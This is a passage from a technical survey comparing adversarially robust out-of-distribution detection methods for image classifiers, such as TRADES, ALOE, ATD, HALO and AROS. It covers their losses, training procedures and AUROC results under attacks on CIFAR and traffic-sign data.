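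| AT, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.489 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| HAT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.878 | 0.740 | 0.764 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.258 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |

At half the training budget, every detector stays above chance under one-sided attacks. At the full budget, the AT detectors are at chance or below it, and the HAT detectors stay slightly above it if the attacker alters only one side. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested the plain Mahalanobis score and repeated everything with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Of the 48 AUROCs they report for AT and HAT under attack at 8/255, 35 are below 0.5 and the highest is 0.648.

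The relative Mahalanobis score has the best AUROC on unaltered images with both kinds of training, as expected from the 2026 advice, but it has the worst AUROC under the two-sided attack at 8/255. Someone who chooses a detector by its performance on unaltered images may therefore choose the one that an attacker damages most.

With the MSP, ID→OOD attacks do only very slightly less damage than OOD→ID attacks, and with the other two scores they usually do more. This is surprising because both kinds of training use only ID images, so one would expect ID→OOD attacks to do much less damage. The reason is probably partly that many altered ID images still have a high loss at 8/255, which leaves their scores unprotected, and partly that the steadier response the network learns on ID images seems to extend to OOD images.

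A network's AUROC under attack also depends on its AUROC before the attack. With the MSP, the undefended vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.448 under ID→OOD attacks at 8/255, close to the AT network's 0.462, because it started at 0.975 and the AT network started at 0.735. When the attack also altered the OOD images, the undefended transformer's AUROC dropped to 0.002.

When TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, was the ID data, AT and HAT had AUROCs below 0.5 with all four scores, even under attacks limited to 4/255. This was true whether the attacker altered the ID or the OOD images. The Mahalanobis score on the AT network had an AUROC of only 0.397 before any attack.

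### When classifier training beats detector training

A 2025 comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues seems to contradict the view that a robust detector needs more than a robust classifier. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES and no outliers, used GEN as the detection score, and attacked with perturbations of size 8/255.

| OOD images | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
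|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.770 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.492 |
| House numbers | 0.801 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.518 |
| Textures | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.630 | 0.481 |
| Scenery | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.492 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.516 | 0.383 | 0.459 | 0.336 |

On every set except the digits, TRADES had a higher two-sided AUROC than OSAD, ATD and ALOE, three methods designed for robust detection. ALOE even trains on altered outliers as well as altered ID images, using the ordinary adversarial loss for both.

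All four detectors did poorly in this comparison. TRADES did best, but its two-sided AUROCs on those five sets range from 0.445 to 0.518, which is close to guessing.

When Lyons Keenan and colleagues altered only ID images, TRADES had the highest AUROC of the four on four of the six sets. When they altered only OOD images, it was not the best on any set, and ATD, which trains on altered outliers, beat it on five. As one would expect, TRADES is strongest on altered ID images, which it trains on, and its lead there outweighs a smaller deficit on altered OOD images.

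ALOE's weaker results are harder to dismiss, because TRADES outperformed it on five sets even when only the OOD images were altered. But the two methods differ in their loss as well as their training images, since ALOE has no stability term. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ALOE started slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.738, but the two-sided attack lowered it by 0.419, compared with 0.273 for TRADES. Evidently, a well-chosen loss on ID images alone can protect a detector better than a less suitable loss on both kinds of image. This is little evidence about whether outliers help when the loss stays the same. HALO, which adds a TRADES-type term for outliers and the helper term from HAT, had a higher two-sided AUROC than TRADES on all six sets.

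The earlier two-dimensional example proved that a robust classifier doesn't guarantee a robust detector, but training one can still help detection. An outlier-exposure network of the same architecture had AUROCs below 0.08 in all of these attacked tests, so TRADES clearly helps. But the TRADES network could hardly tell the digits from CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attack.

### What remains at each budget

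Because the networks start from different levels, the table compares the results above by the share of each detector's margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) that remains under attack. For example, if a detector's AUROC is 0.821 on unaltered images and 0.613 under attack, its margin falls from 0.321 to 0.113, and 35% remains. The ID data is CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset. The TRADES figures use averages over the six OOD sets, and a dash means that the researchers reported no such test.

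| Budget | Training and score | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ADV, MSP (traffic signs) | – | – | 92% |
| 1/255 | ADV, MSP | – | – | 45% |
| 4/255 | AT, OpenMax | 48% | 55% | none |
| 4/255 | HAT, OpenMax | 71% | 75% | 41% |
| 8/255 | AT, OpenMax | none | 3% | none |
| 8/255 | HAT, OpenMax | 35% | 46% | none |
| 8/255 | TRADES, GEN | 35% | 48% | none |

HAT and TRADES give almost the same results at a perturbation budget of 8/255, although different teams trained and attacked them and used different OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the better kinds of classifier training seem to preserve between a third and a half of the detector's margin at this budget if the attacker alters only the in-distribution images or only the OOD images, and none of it if the attacker alters both. Ordinary adversarial training preserves almost none of the margin in either case.

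Even these percentages somewhat overstate the protection, because each is relative to a margin that adversarial training had usually already reduced. Relative to the undefended network's margin on unaltered images, the 45% for ADV at 1/255 becomes 40%.

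## How is a detector trained against attacks on itself?

Training the classifier isn't enough to protect the detector, so developers also attack the detector during training. They use stand-in outliers in place of the out-of-distribution inputs, such as mailboxes, that the detector will receive later.

### Attacking the outliers

The outlier exposure loss on one image, which is lowest when the output is even, is

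$$u(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')$$

ACET, the remedy that Hein and colleagues proposed for overconfidence on altered noise, puts an attack inside this term. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} u(x'+\delta)\right]$$

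For each outlier, PGD searches for the permitted change that makes the output most uneven, which amounts to an OOD→ID attack. Training then makes the output on the altered outlier more even. The ID images are not altered. Hein and colleagues used noise as the outliers.

ATOM, from 2021, also trains on unaltered ID images. It adds an extra class, $K+1$, for outliers and uses the probability of that class to decide what to reject. It picks outliers that are hard for the current network to reject, because the network already rejects most pictures in a large collection and training on them changes it little. An outlier given a probability of 0.99 for the extra class has a loss of 0.01, while one given 0.20 has a loss of 1.61. ATOM also alters some of the chosen outliers to bring them closer to the detector's boundary.

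Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Attacks that make out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs look ID lowered its average AUROC from 0.967 to 0.646. ATOM has almost no protection against the reverse attacks, which make ID inputs look OOD.

### Attacking both sets

ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts an attack inside both terms:

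$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} u(x'+\delta)\right]$$

RATIO has the same objective but limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value.

The first term in ALOE is ordinary adversarial training, so it attacks the stop sign's classification rather than its detection score, though this training also helps keep the MSP high. The second term comes from ACET.

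With a budget of 1/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 labelled ID images and 128 outliers.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
3. Take two PGD steps of 1/255, raising $-\log p_y$ for the ID images and $u$ for the outliers.
4. Add the average loss on the altered ID images to $\lambda$ times the average loss on the altered outliers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.
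5. Change the weights to lower this sum.

Suppose the network has only three classes, "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and the step includes one stop sign and one outlier, a park bench. The logits below are invented.

| Image | Logits before the attack | Logits after the attack | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Park bench | (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) | (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.11 | 1.82 |

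The total is 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.82 = 1.51, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered pair. To lower it, training has to raise the "stop" logit on the altered sign and lower it on the altered bench. Both corrections change the same weights, so they conflict if the attack has made the features of the two images similar. The network's confidence may then end up lower on the sign and too high on the bench.

### What each attack adds at 1/255

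Chen and colleagues also trained a version called AOE, short for adversarial learning with outlier exposure, which alters the ID images but not the outliers. Comparing it with ALOE shows the effect of altering the outliers too. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a two-sided attack at 1/255, with the MSP as the detection score. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.

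| Method | ID images in training | Outliers in training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | unaltered | unaltered | 0.985 | 0.251 | 100% |
| ADV | altered | none | 0.872 | 0.667 | 98.4% |
| AOE | altered | unaltered | 0.978 | 0.784 | 88.9% |
| ALOE | altered | altered | 0.983 | 0.913 | 54.0% |

Training on unaltered outliers restores most of the detection ability lost through adversarial training, and altering the outliers adds another 0.129 to the AUROC under attack. Classification accuracy falls only slightly. ALOE classifies 93.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.1% for an undefended network, and 84.0% under a classifier attack, compared with 84.8% for ADV.

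On traffic signs, ALOE had an AUROC of 0.990 under attack and accepted only 0.7% of the altered OOD images at the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.612 and it accepted 92%, so the method performed poorly with a hundred classes even at the smallest possible attack budget.

### ALOE at larger budgets

Chen's team found that ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.833 at 2/255 and 0.755 at 4/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE at 8/255 and tested it with the MSP. Under the two-sided attack, they measured an AUROC of 0.373 at 4/255, about half the value Chen's team found, and 0.287 at 8/255.

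The choice of OOD test images probably explains part of the gap. In the retest at 8/255, ALOE's AUROC was 0.516 on LSUN and 0.504 on iSUN, both collections of scenes, but between 0.193 and 0.228 on the other six test sets. Chen's team had tested on six sets, three of which were iSUN and two versions of LSUN. The networks and training budgets also differed.

The retest included AOE as well, and at the larger budget the benefit of altering the outliers nearly disappears:

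| AUROC at 8/255 | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOE | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |

Altering the training outliers raised the AUROC by only 0.011 when an attacker altered OOD images, which is where it should help most. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when the training outliers are a close proxy for the OOD test images, and that they usually aren't. This explains why a network may learn little about mailboxes from altered park benches, but not why the same idea worked so much better with a budget of 1/255. A plausible reason is that a larger budget gives the attacker more ways to make the sign and the bench look alike to the network, so no setting of the weights satisfies both terms.

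### A separate network for the detector

ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, uses separate outputs for classification and detection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues start with a classifier already trained with HAT, the variant of TRADES with a helper term, and remove its last layer. The remaining layers turn an image into features $h(x)$. A second, small network, the discriminator $\mathcal{D}$, takes these features and outputs a detection score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning ID.

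A third network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into made-up features and tries to get the discriminator to accept them. The three parts of the objective cover ID images, real outliers and generated features:

$$\min_G \max_{\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[\log \min_{\delta} \mathcal{D}(h(x+\delta))\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\log\left(1-\max_{\delta}\mathcal{D}(h(x'+\delta))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-\mathcal{D}(G(z))\right)\right]$$

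Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the outliers are food images from the Food-101 dataset. In the first term, PGD lowers the score of an ID image, which is a true ID→OOD attack, unlike the classifier attack in ALOE. In the second term, it raises the score of an outlier. The third term needs no PGD because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. The generator produces features, which are easier to generate than whole images, so it has a better chance of covering many kinds of unfamiliar input.

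At an attack budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ATD had average AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.862 under the one-sided attacks and 0.693 under the two-sided attack. On CIFAR-100, its two-sided AUROC was 0.553. No other defence in the paper had a two-sided AUROC above 0.415 on either dataset at this budget.

Much of this protection comes from how the classifier that supplies the features was trained. When Azizmalayeri's team used features from an ordinary network instead, the two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.029. With HAT features and a discriminator trained without attacks, it was 0.511. Attacking the discriminator during training raised it to 0.693.

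### Stability on both sets

HALO goes back to a single network with a softmax output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply the stability term from TRADES to the outliers as well as the ID images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x) + \beta\max_{\delta} D(x,\delta) - \gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\log K - H(x') + \beta\max_{\delta} D(x',\delta)\right]$$

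$D$ is the divergence between the outputs before and after the attack, and $H(x')$ is the entropy of the output on the outlier. The term with $\gamma$ is the helper term from HAT, where $\tilde y$ is the label that an ordinary network gives to $x+\delta$. The default weights are $\beta = 3$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 2$.

For the park bench, the unaltered output is nearly even, so $\log K - H$ is only 0.008. The attack changes the logits from (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) to (3, 0.5, 0.5), which gives a divergence of 0.58 between the two outputs. Multiplied by $\beta$, this divergence makes up almost all of the loss on this outlier.

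In both halves, the attack searches for the largest divergence from the network's output on the unaltered image. On ID images, the first term pushes that output towards certainty, so the largest change makes the network less certain or moves it to another class. On outliers, the unaltered output becomes even across the classes, so the attack can move far from it only by making the network more confident. As training goes on, the same procedure therefore turns into something like an ID→OOD attack on the ID images and an OOD→ID attack on the outliers.

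The next table gives HALO's AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and attacks at 8/255. The last column gives ATD's results in the same test. Both methods used TIN597, a collection of small photographs, as outliers.

| OOD images | HALO, no attack | HALO, ID altered | HALO, OOD altered | HALO, both altered | ATD, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 | 0.350 |
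| TinyImageNet | 0.907 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.406 |
| House numbers | 0.946 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.376 |
| Textures | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.706 | 0.460 |
| Scenery | 0.897 | 0.749 | 0.746 | 0.550 | 0.388 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.923 | 0.824 | 0.890 | 0.771 | 0.955 |

HALO stays above chance in every test except the two-sided one with CIFAR-100. ATD does far better than HALO on digits, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training with a generator overfits to this simple dataset.

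### Do the outliers help if the loss stays the same?

HALO's developers trained several versions at 8/255 and chose the weights so that the classifiers were about equally robust. The AUROCs are averages over the six OOD sets and three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy, AutoAttack | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.0% | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.463 |
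| HAT | 47.6% | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.626 | 0.437 |
| HALO without the helper term | 47.1% | 0.902 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.588 |
| HALO | 47.6% | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| HALO with a second helper term, on outliers | 42.8% | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.764 | 0.511 |

The first and third rows use the same stability term with the same weight, but only the third has outliers. On CIFAR-10, adding outliers raises the AUROC in every column, by 0.125 under the two-sided attack.

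But the attacks do at least as much damage to HALO as to TRADES. Altering the ID images lowers detection performance by 0.143 for TRADES and 0.145 for HALO without the helper term, and altering both sets lowers it by 0.257 and 0.314. HALO performs better under attack mainly because it also performs better without one. Its scores for ID and OOD images start further apart, so the attacker has to move them further. The comparison doesn't include a version trained on unaltered outliers, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on attacking the outliers during training.

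The second helper term lets the output change just beyond the budget. This is useful on ID images, because test images closely resemble training images, but it does harm when applied to outliers. Test OOD images may look nothing like the training outliers, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a wide margin around each outlier helps the network generalise to them. The term reduces that margin.

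A developer could give the two stability terms different weights to suit the attack that worries them most, but the effect is small. With weights of 3 on ID images and 2 on outliers, the average AUROC was 0.780 under ID→OOD attacks and 0.804 under OOD→ID attacks. With weights of 2 and 5, the averages were 0.776 and 0.807.

With traffic signs as the ID data, HALO's AUROC at 8/255 was 0.998 without an attack and 0.943 under the two-sided attack, compared with 0.810 for ATD, 0.595 for TRADES and 0.539 for ALOE. The only OOD images in this test were textures, which are easy to tell from signs. Foreign road signs would be harder to detect.

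On CIFAR-100, HALO's average AUROC was 0.772 without an attack and 0.520 under either one-sided attack. Under the two-sided attack it was 0.301, about the same as the 0.300 for TRADES, which uses no outliers.

### Two scores for one detector

ATD's two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.693 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues introduced it, but 0.489 when Lyons Keenan and colleagues retested it, with scores between 0.350 and 0.460 on five of the six OOD sets. Both teams attacked the detection score using PGD at 8/255. The original attack took 100 steps of 0.2/255 and the retest took 40 steps of 0.5/255, so the steps add up to 20/255 in both. The original attack is, if anything, stronger because it has more steps, so the attack settings can't explain the retest's lower score.

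Much of the difference comes from the test images. ATD's average covers eight OOD sets, including digits, where it scored 0.902, and photographs of flowers, where it scored 0.937. The paper also reports 0.380 on CIFAR-100 but leaves it out of the average. The retest includes CIFAR-100 but omits the flowers and the LSUN and iSUN scenes, where ATD had scored 0.690 and 0.668.

Training data matters too. Azizmalayeri's team used features from a classifier trained with about 500,000 extra images. Another group had collected such images by running a classifier over 80 Million Tiny Images and keeping the 50,000 that it assigned most confidently to each CIFAR-10 class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left these images out of their main comparison because the other methods didn't have them, then ran a second comparison in which both ATD and HALO had them.

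The two papers share four OOD sets, which makes it possible to separate the causes. All figures are for ATD with both sides altered.

| OOD images | Original paper | Retest without extra data | Retest with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.447 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.470 | 0.406 | 0.523 |
| Scenery | 0.607 | 0.388 | 0.517 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.902 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Average of these four | 0.590 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
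| Average in the paper | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.591 |

Restricting the original results to the four shared sets lowers the average from 0.693 to 0.590, which is half the gap. Switching to the retest's version, trained without extra data, lowers it to 0.525. Adding house numbers and textures, the other two sets in the retest, lowers it to 0.489. With the extra data, ATD scores slightly higher on the shared sets in the retest than in its own paper, so there is no sign that the retest put it at a disadvantage in some other way.

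The results still differ on scenery, where the original figure is 0.607 and the retest with extra data gives 0.517. The training outliers may explain the difference, since one team used food and the other used TIN597, but the network and the length of training also changed.

The extra data also narrows HALO's lead. In that comparison, HALO's two-sided average was 0.608 and ATD's was 0.591. Without the digits, the averages are 0.591 for HALO and 0.518 for ATD. HALO still seems the better detector for photographs, though by less than the main table suggests. A single average is weak evidence about either method when one easy set can change it this much.

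### Making outliers that are close enough

The experiments so far took their outliers from whatever collection was available. *RODEO* tested the effect of a poorly matched collection. It trained ALOE and ATD with TinyImageNet as the outliers, then with house numbers, digits or noise instead, keeping everything else the same. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, these replacements made detection notably worse, particularly under attack.

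They explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for ID images, $a'$ for training outliers and $a$ for OOD test images. The best boundary between ID images and training outliers is then at $a'/2$. If an attacker can move any score by $\varepsilon$, the detector accepts a share $1-\Phi(a - a'/2 - \varepsilon)$ of the OOD test images, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

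With $a = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, if the training outliers also have mean 4, the boundary is at 2 and the detector accepts 6.7% of altered OOD images. It accepts 30.9% if the training outliers have mean 6, and 69.1% if they have mean 8. More distant training outliers move the boundary farther from the ID images, and near-OOD images fall between the two.

Outliers also need to lie in all directions from the ID images, so that the detector learns a boundary that surrounds those images. If the outliers all lie in one direction, the detector learns a boundary on that side only and accepts everything on the other.

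*RODEO* therefore makes its own outliers from the ID images:

1. Starting from a class name such as "screw", find words with similar meanings, such as "nail", and add phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". Discard words too close to the original.
2. Add noise to a picture of a screw and let a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, rebuild it. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, steers each step towards "nail".
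3. Discard results that CLIP still considers too similar to the ID class.
4. Train a network to separate the ID images from these outliers, with PGD altering both.

*RODEO* reports AUROCs under attack up to 50% higher than those of existing methods. The comparison includes EXOE and PLP, two detectors built directly on CLIP. Large pre-trained models are good at recognising unfamiliar images, but they are not necessarily harder to attack, as Azizmalayeri's tests of an undefended vision transformer showed. In *RODEO*, the vision-language model supplies training material, and the robustness comes from adversarial training.

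### One step along the energy gradient

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier also trained on synthetic outliers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025). They abbreviate their method to AOE, which is also the name of the ALOE variant by Chen and colleagues. Botschen's AOE alters only the outliers, as ACET does, whereas Chen's alters only the ID images.

The outliers come from a generator that had learned from the ID images alone. Feeding it more widely scattered random numbers than it saw in training produces distorted pictures that belong to no class. About 10,000 of them were enough, so nobody has to collect outliers or check that they contain no ID classes. Each outlier then gets a single large step that raises its energy score:

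$$\hat{x} = x' + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x S_{\text{energy}}(x')\right)$$

After the network has been trained as a classifier, it trains for ten more rounds on ID images and these altered outliers, using the outlier exposure loss.

The main benefit is better detection when nobody attacks. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the AUROC of the energy score was 0.818 after training without outliers, 0.844 with unaltered outliers, 0.911 with random noise added to them and 0.937 with the gradient step. On CIFAR-10, random noise did almost as well as the gradient step, with 0.966 against 0.968. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 75.5% to 74.8%. Botschen and colleagues also found that altering the ID images made the results much worse, and that PGD on the outliers did worse than the single gradient step.

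Their evidence for robustness is weaker. They altered only the OOD images, with one gradient step, and found that the detector still performed well above chance even at a budget of 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is large enough to turn any image into any other, so no detector could withstand an attack that used it well. The result shows that the detector resists one large step better than ordinary outlier exposure does. A test with many small steps within a budget of 8/255 would be more informative.

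### Pulling features back to a fixed point

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, use made-up features of OOD images instead of real outlier images. Their method, AROS, starts with a classifier trained against PGD on ID images. They fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and draw the made-up features from its outer region, where the density is below a small value such as 0.001.

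A further layer then moves the features $z$ along a path that a differential equation defines:

$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = g(z(t))$$

A point $z^*$ with $g(z^*) = 0$ stays where it is. It is stable if points that start nearby remain nearby, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. In one dimension, $g(z) = -2(z - z^*)$ makes $z^*$ asymptotically stable, and a perturbation of 1 in the features shrinks to 0.14 after one unit of time. With many features, $z^*$ is asymptotically stable if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $z^*$ have negative real parts, which the training loss encourages. ID and OOD features should end up at different fixed points, and a last layer with orthogonal weights keeps the two far apart.

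Mirzaei and Mathis report that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AROS raises the AUROC under attack from 0.378, the best earlier result in their comparison, to 0.801. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rises from 0.290 to 0.670. They attack both ID and OOD images using PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 0.380 for ATD on the same pair, very close to 0.378, so the baseline looks fair.

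By that measure AROS is well ahead of HALO, which scored 0.489 on the first pair and 0.241 on the second. The design calls for caution, first because stability guarantees only that small shifts near a fixed point die out, and a change of 8/255 in the pixels may cause a large shift in the features. Second, a layer that shrinks perturbations also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so an attack may miss a harmful change that exists. Mirzaei and Mathis also used AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it, but replacing the stabilising layer with a simpler one when computing gradients would test for this second problem more directly.

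Other recent results are hard to compare with these. Li and colleagues train SaGD against the Jitter attack but test it only with attacks on the classifier, and Stoica and colleagues may not have attacked ROSS's final score. Among methods tested with attacks on the detector itself, AROS has the highest two-sided AUROC on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair. HALO has the best results among those that include a breakdown by OOD set and tests with transferred attacks and a gradient-free attack.

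## What does training against detector attacks leave unprotected?

Adversarial training mainly protects the output that the simulated attack targets, on images like those the attack alters. A traffic-sign network trained only on altered outliers may still misclassify an altered stop sign or reject it as an outlier. Networks trained on both altered outliers and altered in-distribution images do better, but they remain weak against other kinds of perturbation and on datasets larger than CIFAR-10.

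### Legitimate images that the detector rejects

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a detector by two error rates. The share of OOD images it accepts is measured in the worst case over all permitted perturbations, but the share of ID images it rejects is measured only on unaltered images. Neither rate counts an attack that makes the detector reject an ID image, such as a stop sign. The training likewise alters only outliers.

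Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM against both attacks at 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The values are AUROCs.

| OOD images | No attack | OOD altered | ID altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.914 | 0.498 | 0.033 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.973 | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| House numbers | 0.989 | 0.513 | 0.257 |
| Textures | 0.988 | 0.768 | 0.114 |
| Scenery | 0.968 | 0.592 | 0.052 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.972 | 0.892 | 0.049 |

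With altered ID images, ATOM averages 0.095. Outlier exposure, which has no defence at all, averages 0.030.

The CIFAR-100 row also puts an upper bound on the share of altered ID images that can pass at the ordinary threshold. At that threshold, ATOM accepts 95% of unaltered ID images and rejects 60.6% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Any altered ID image it accepts must score higher than all the rejected CIFAR-100 images, so if a share $a$ of the altered ID images passes, the AUROC is at least $0.606a$. Since the AUROC is only 0.033, $a$ can't exceed about 0.055, and the detector rejects at least 94% of altered ID images. At that rate, a car that ignores the images its detector rejects would miss nearly every altered stop sign.

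Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same imbalance. In their tests, ATOM's AUROC was 0.447 with OOD images altered and 0.156 with ID images altered. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the scores were 0.728 and 0.089. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of almost exactly zero for ATOM on altered OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, but their version scored below chance even on unaltered TinyImageNet images, so its training had probably failed.

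### Class labels under attack

An objective that attacks only outliers has no worst-case term for the class of an ID image, so the classifier might be as fragile as an undefended one. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested this with ACET, which alters only outliers. They used real photographs as outliers instead of the original method's noise, and compared ACET with adversarial training of the classifier and with their own method, RATIO, which alters both kinds of image.

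They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5 for small pictures and 3.5 for larger ones. A perturbation at either limit, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255. The table shows classification accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "frog".

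| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, no attack | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.9% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% | 28.8% | 96.2% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 94.4% | 68.1% | 93.5% | 47.7% |
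| RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 94.3% | 68.4% | 93.9% | 49.2% |

ACET gives the classifier some protection on CIFAR-10, where it still classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly, though it always does worse than adversarial training of the classifier. Outlier exposure gets none of them right, so the protection must come from altering the outliers. The protection shrinks quickly as the attack budget grows. At a Euclidean length of 1.0, ACET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 15%, compared with 38% for adversarial training.

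Augustin and colleagues suggest that training against attacks on outliers teaches the network not to let spurious features change its confidence, and that this carries over to in-distribution images. If so, an attacker would find it harder to add false evidence for "yield" to an image of a stop sign. But the attacker can also remove evidence for "stop", and the outlier term does not directly prevent that.

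How much carries over may depend on how closely the outliers resemble the ID images. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and house numbers look less like those pictures. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because ACET reached only 6.2% on Restricted ImageNet, where the outliers were other ImageNet photographs. The training attack on those outliers may have been too weak, since it had ten steps, compared with 20 to 40 on the small pictures. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also slightly uneven because ACET used a smaller network than the other methods.

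ACET was also hard to train. On CIFAR-10, the larger network became unstable when the attack stopped finding harmful perturbations during training, and on CIFAR-100 neither network worked. RATIO uses the same outlier term but did not have this problem, which suggests that also perturbing the ID images stabilizes training.

### Can protecting one side weaken the other?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate a possible conflict with a two-dimensional example. They placed outliers to one side of the ID points and added random points to stand in for the output of ATD's generator. They trained a small network to accept the ID points and reject everything else, and varied which points an attacker could move by up to 1 in each coordinate during training.

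| Points altered in training | Effect on the region that the network accepts |
|---|---|
| None | Fits the ID points closely |
| ID points | Widens, but less on the side with the outliers |
| Outliers | Tightens on the side with the outliers |
| Generated points | No gain in robustness on OOD points |
| ID points and outliers | Widens where there are no outliers |

A wider region helps against ID→OOD attacks, and a tighter one helps against OOD→ID attacks.

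The two goals must conflict only when an ID point and an outlier are too close together. Suppose they are a distance $g$ apart, and the boundary lies at a distance $m$ from the ID point. Resisting both attacks requires $m \ge \varepsilon$ and $g - m \ge \varepsilon$, which is possible only if $g \ge 2\varepsilon$. The squares in HALO's two-dimensional experiment met this condition, so one network could handle both attacks. Most pairs of photographs easily meet it at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. A conflict on photographs would therefore have to come from limits on what the network can learn, and measuring its size requires experiments.

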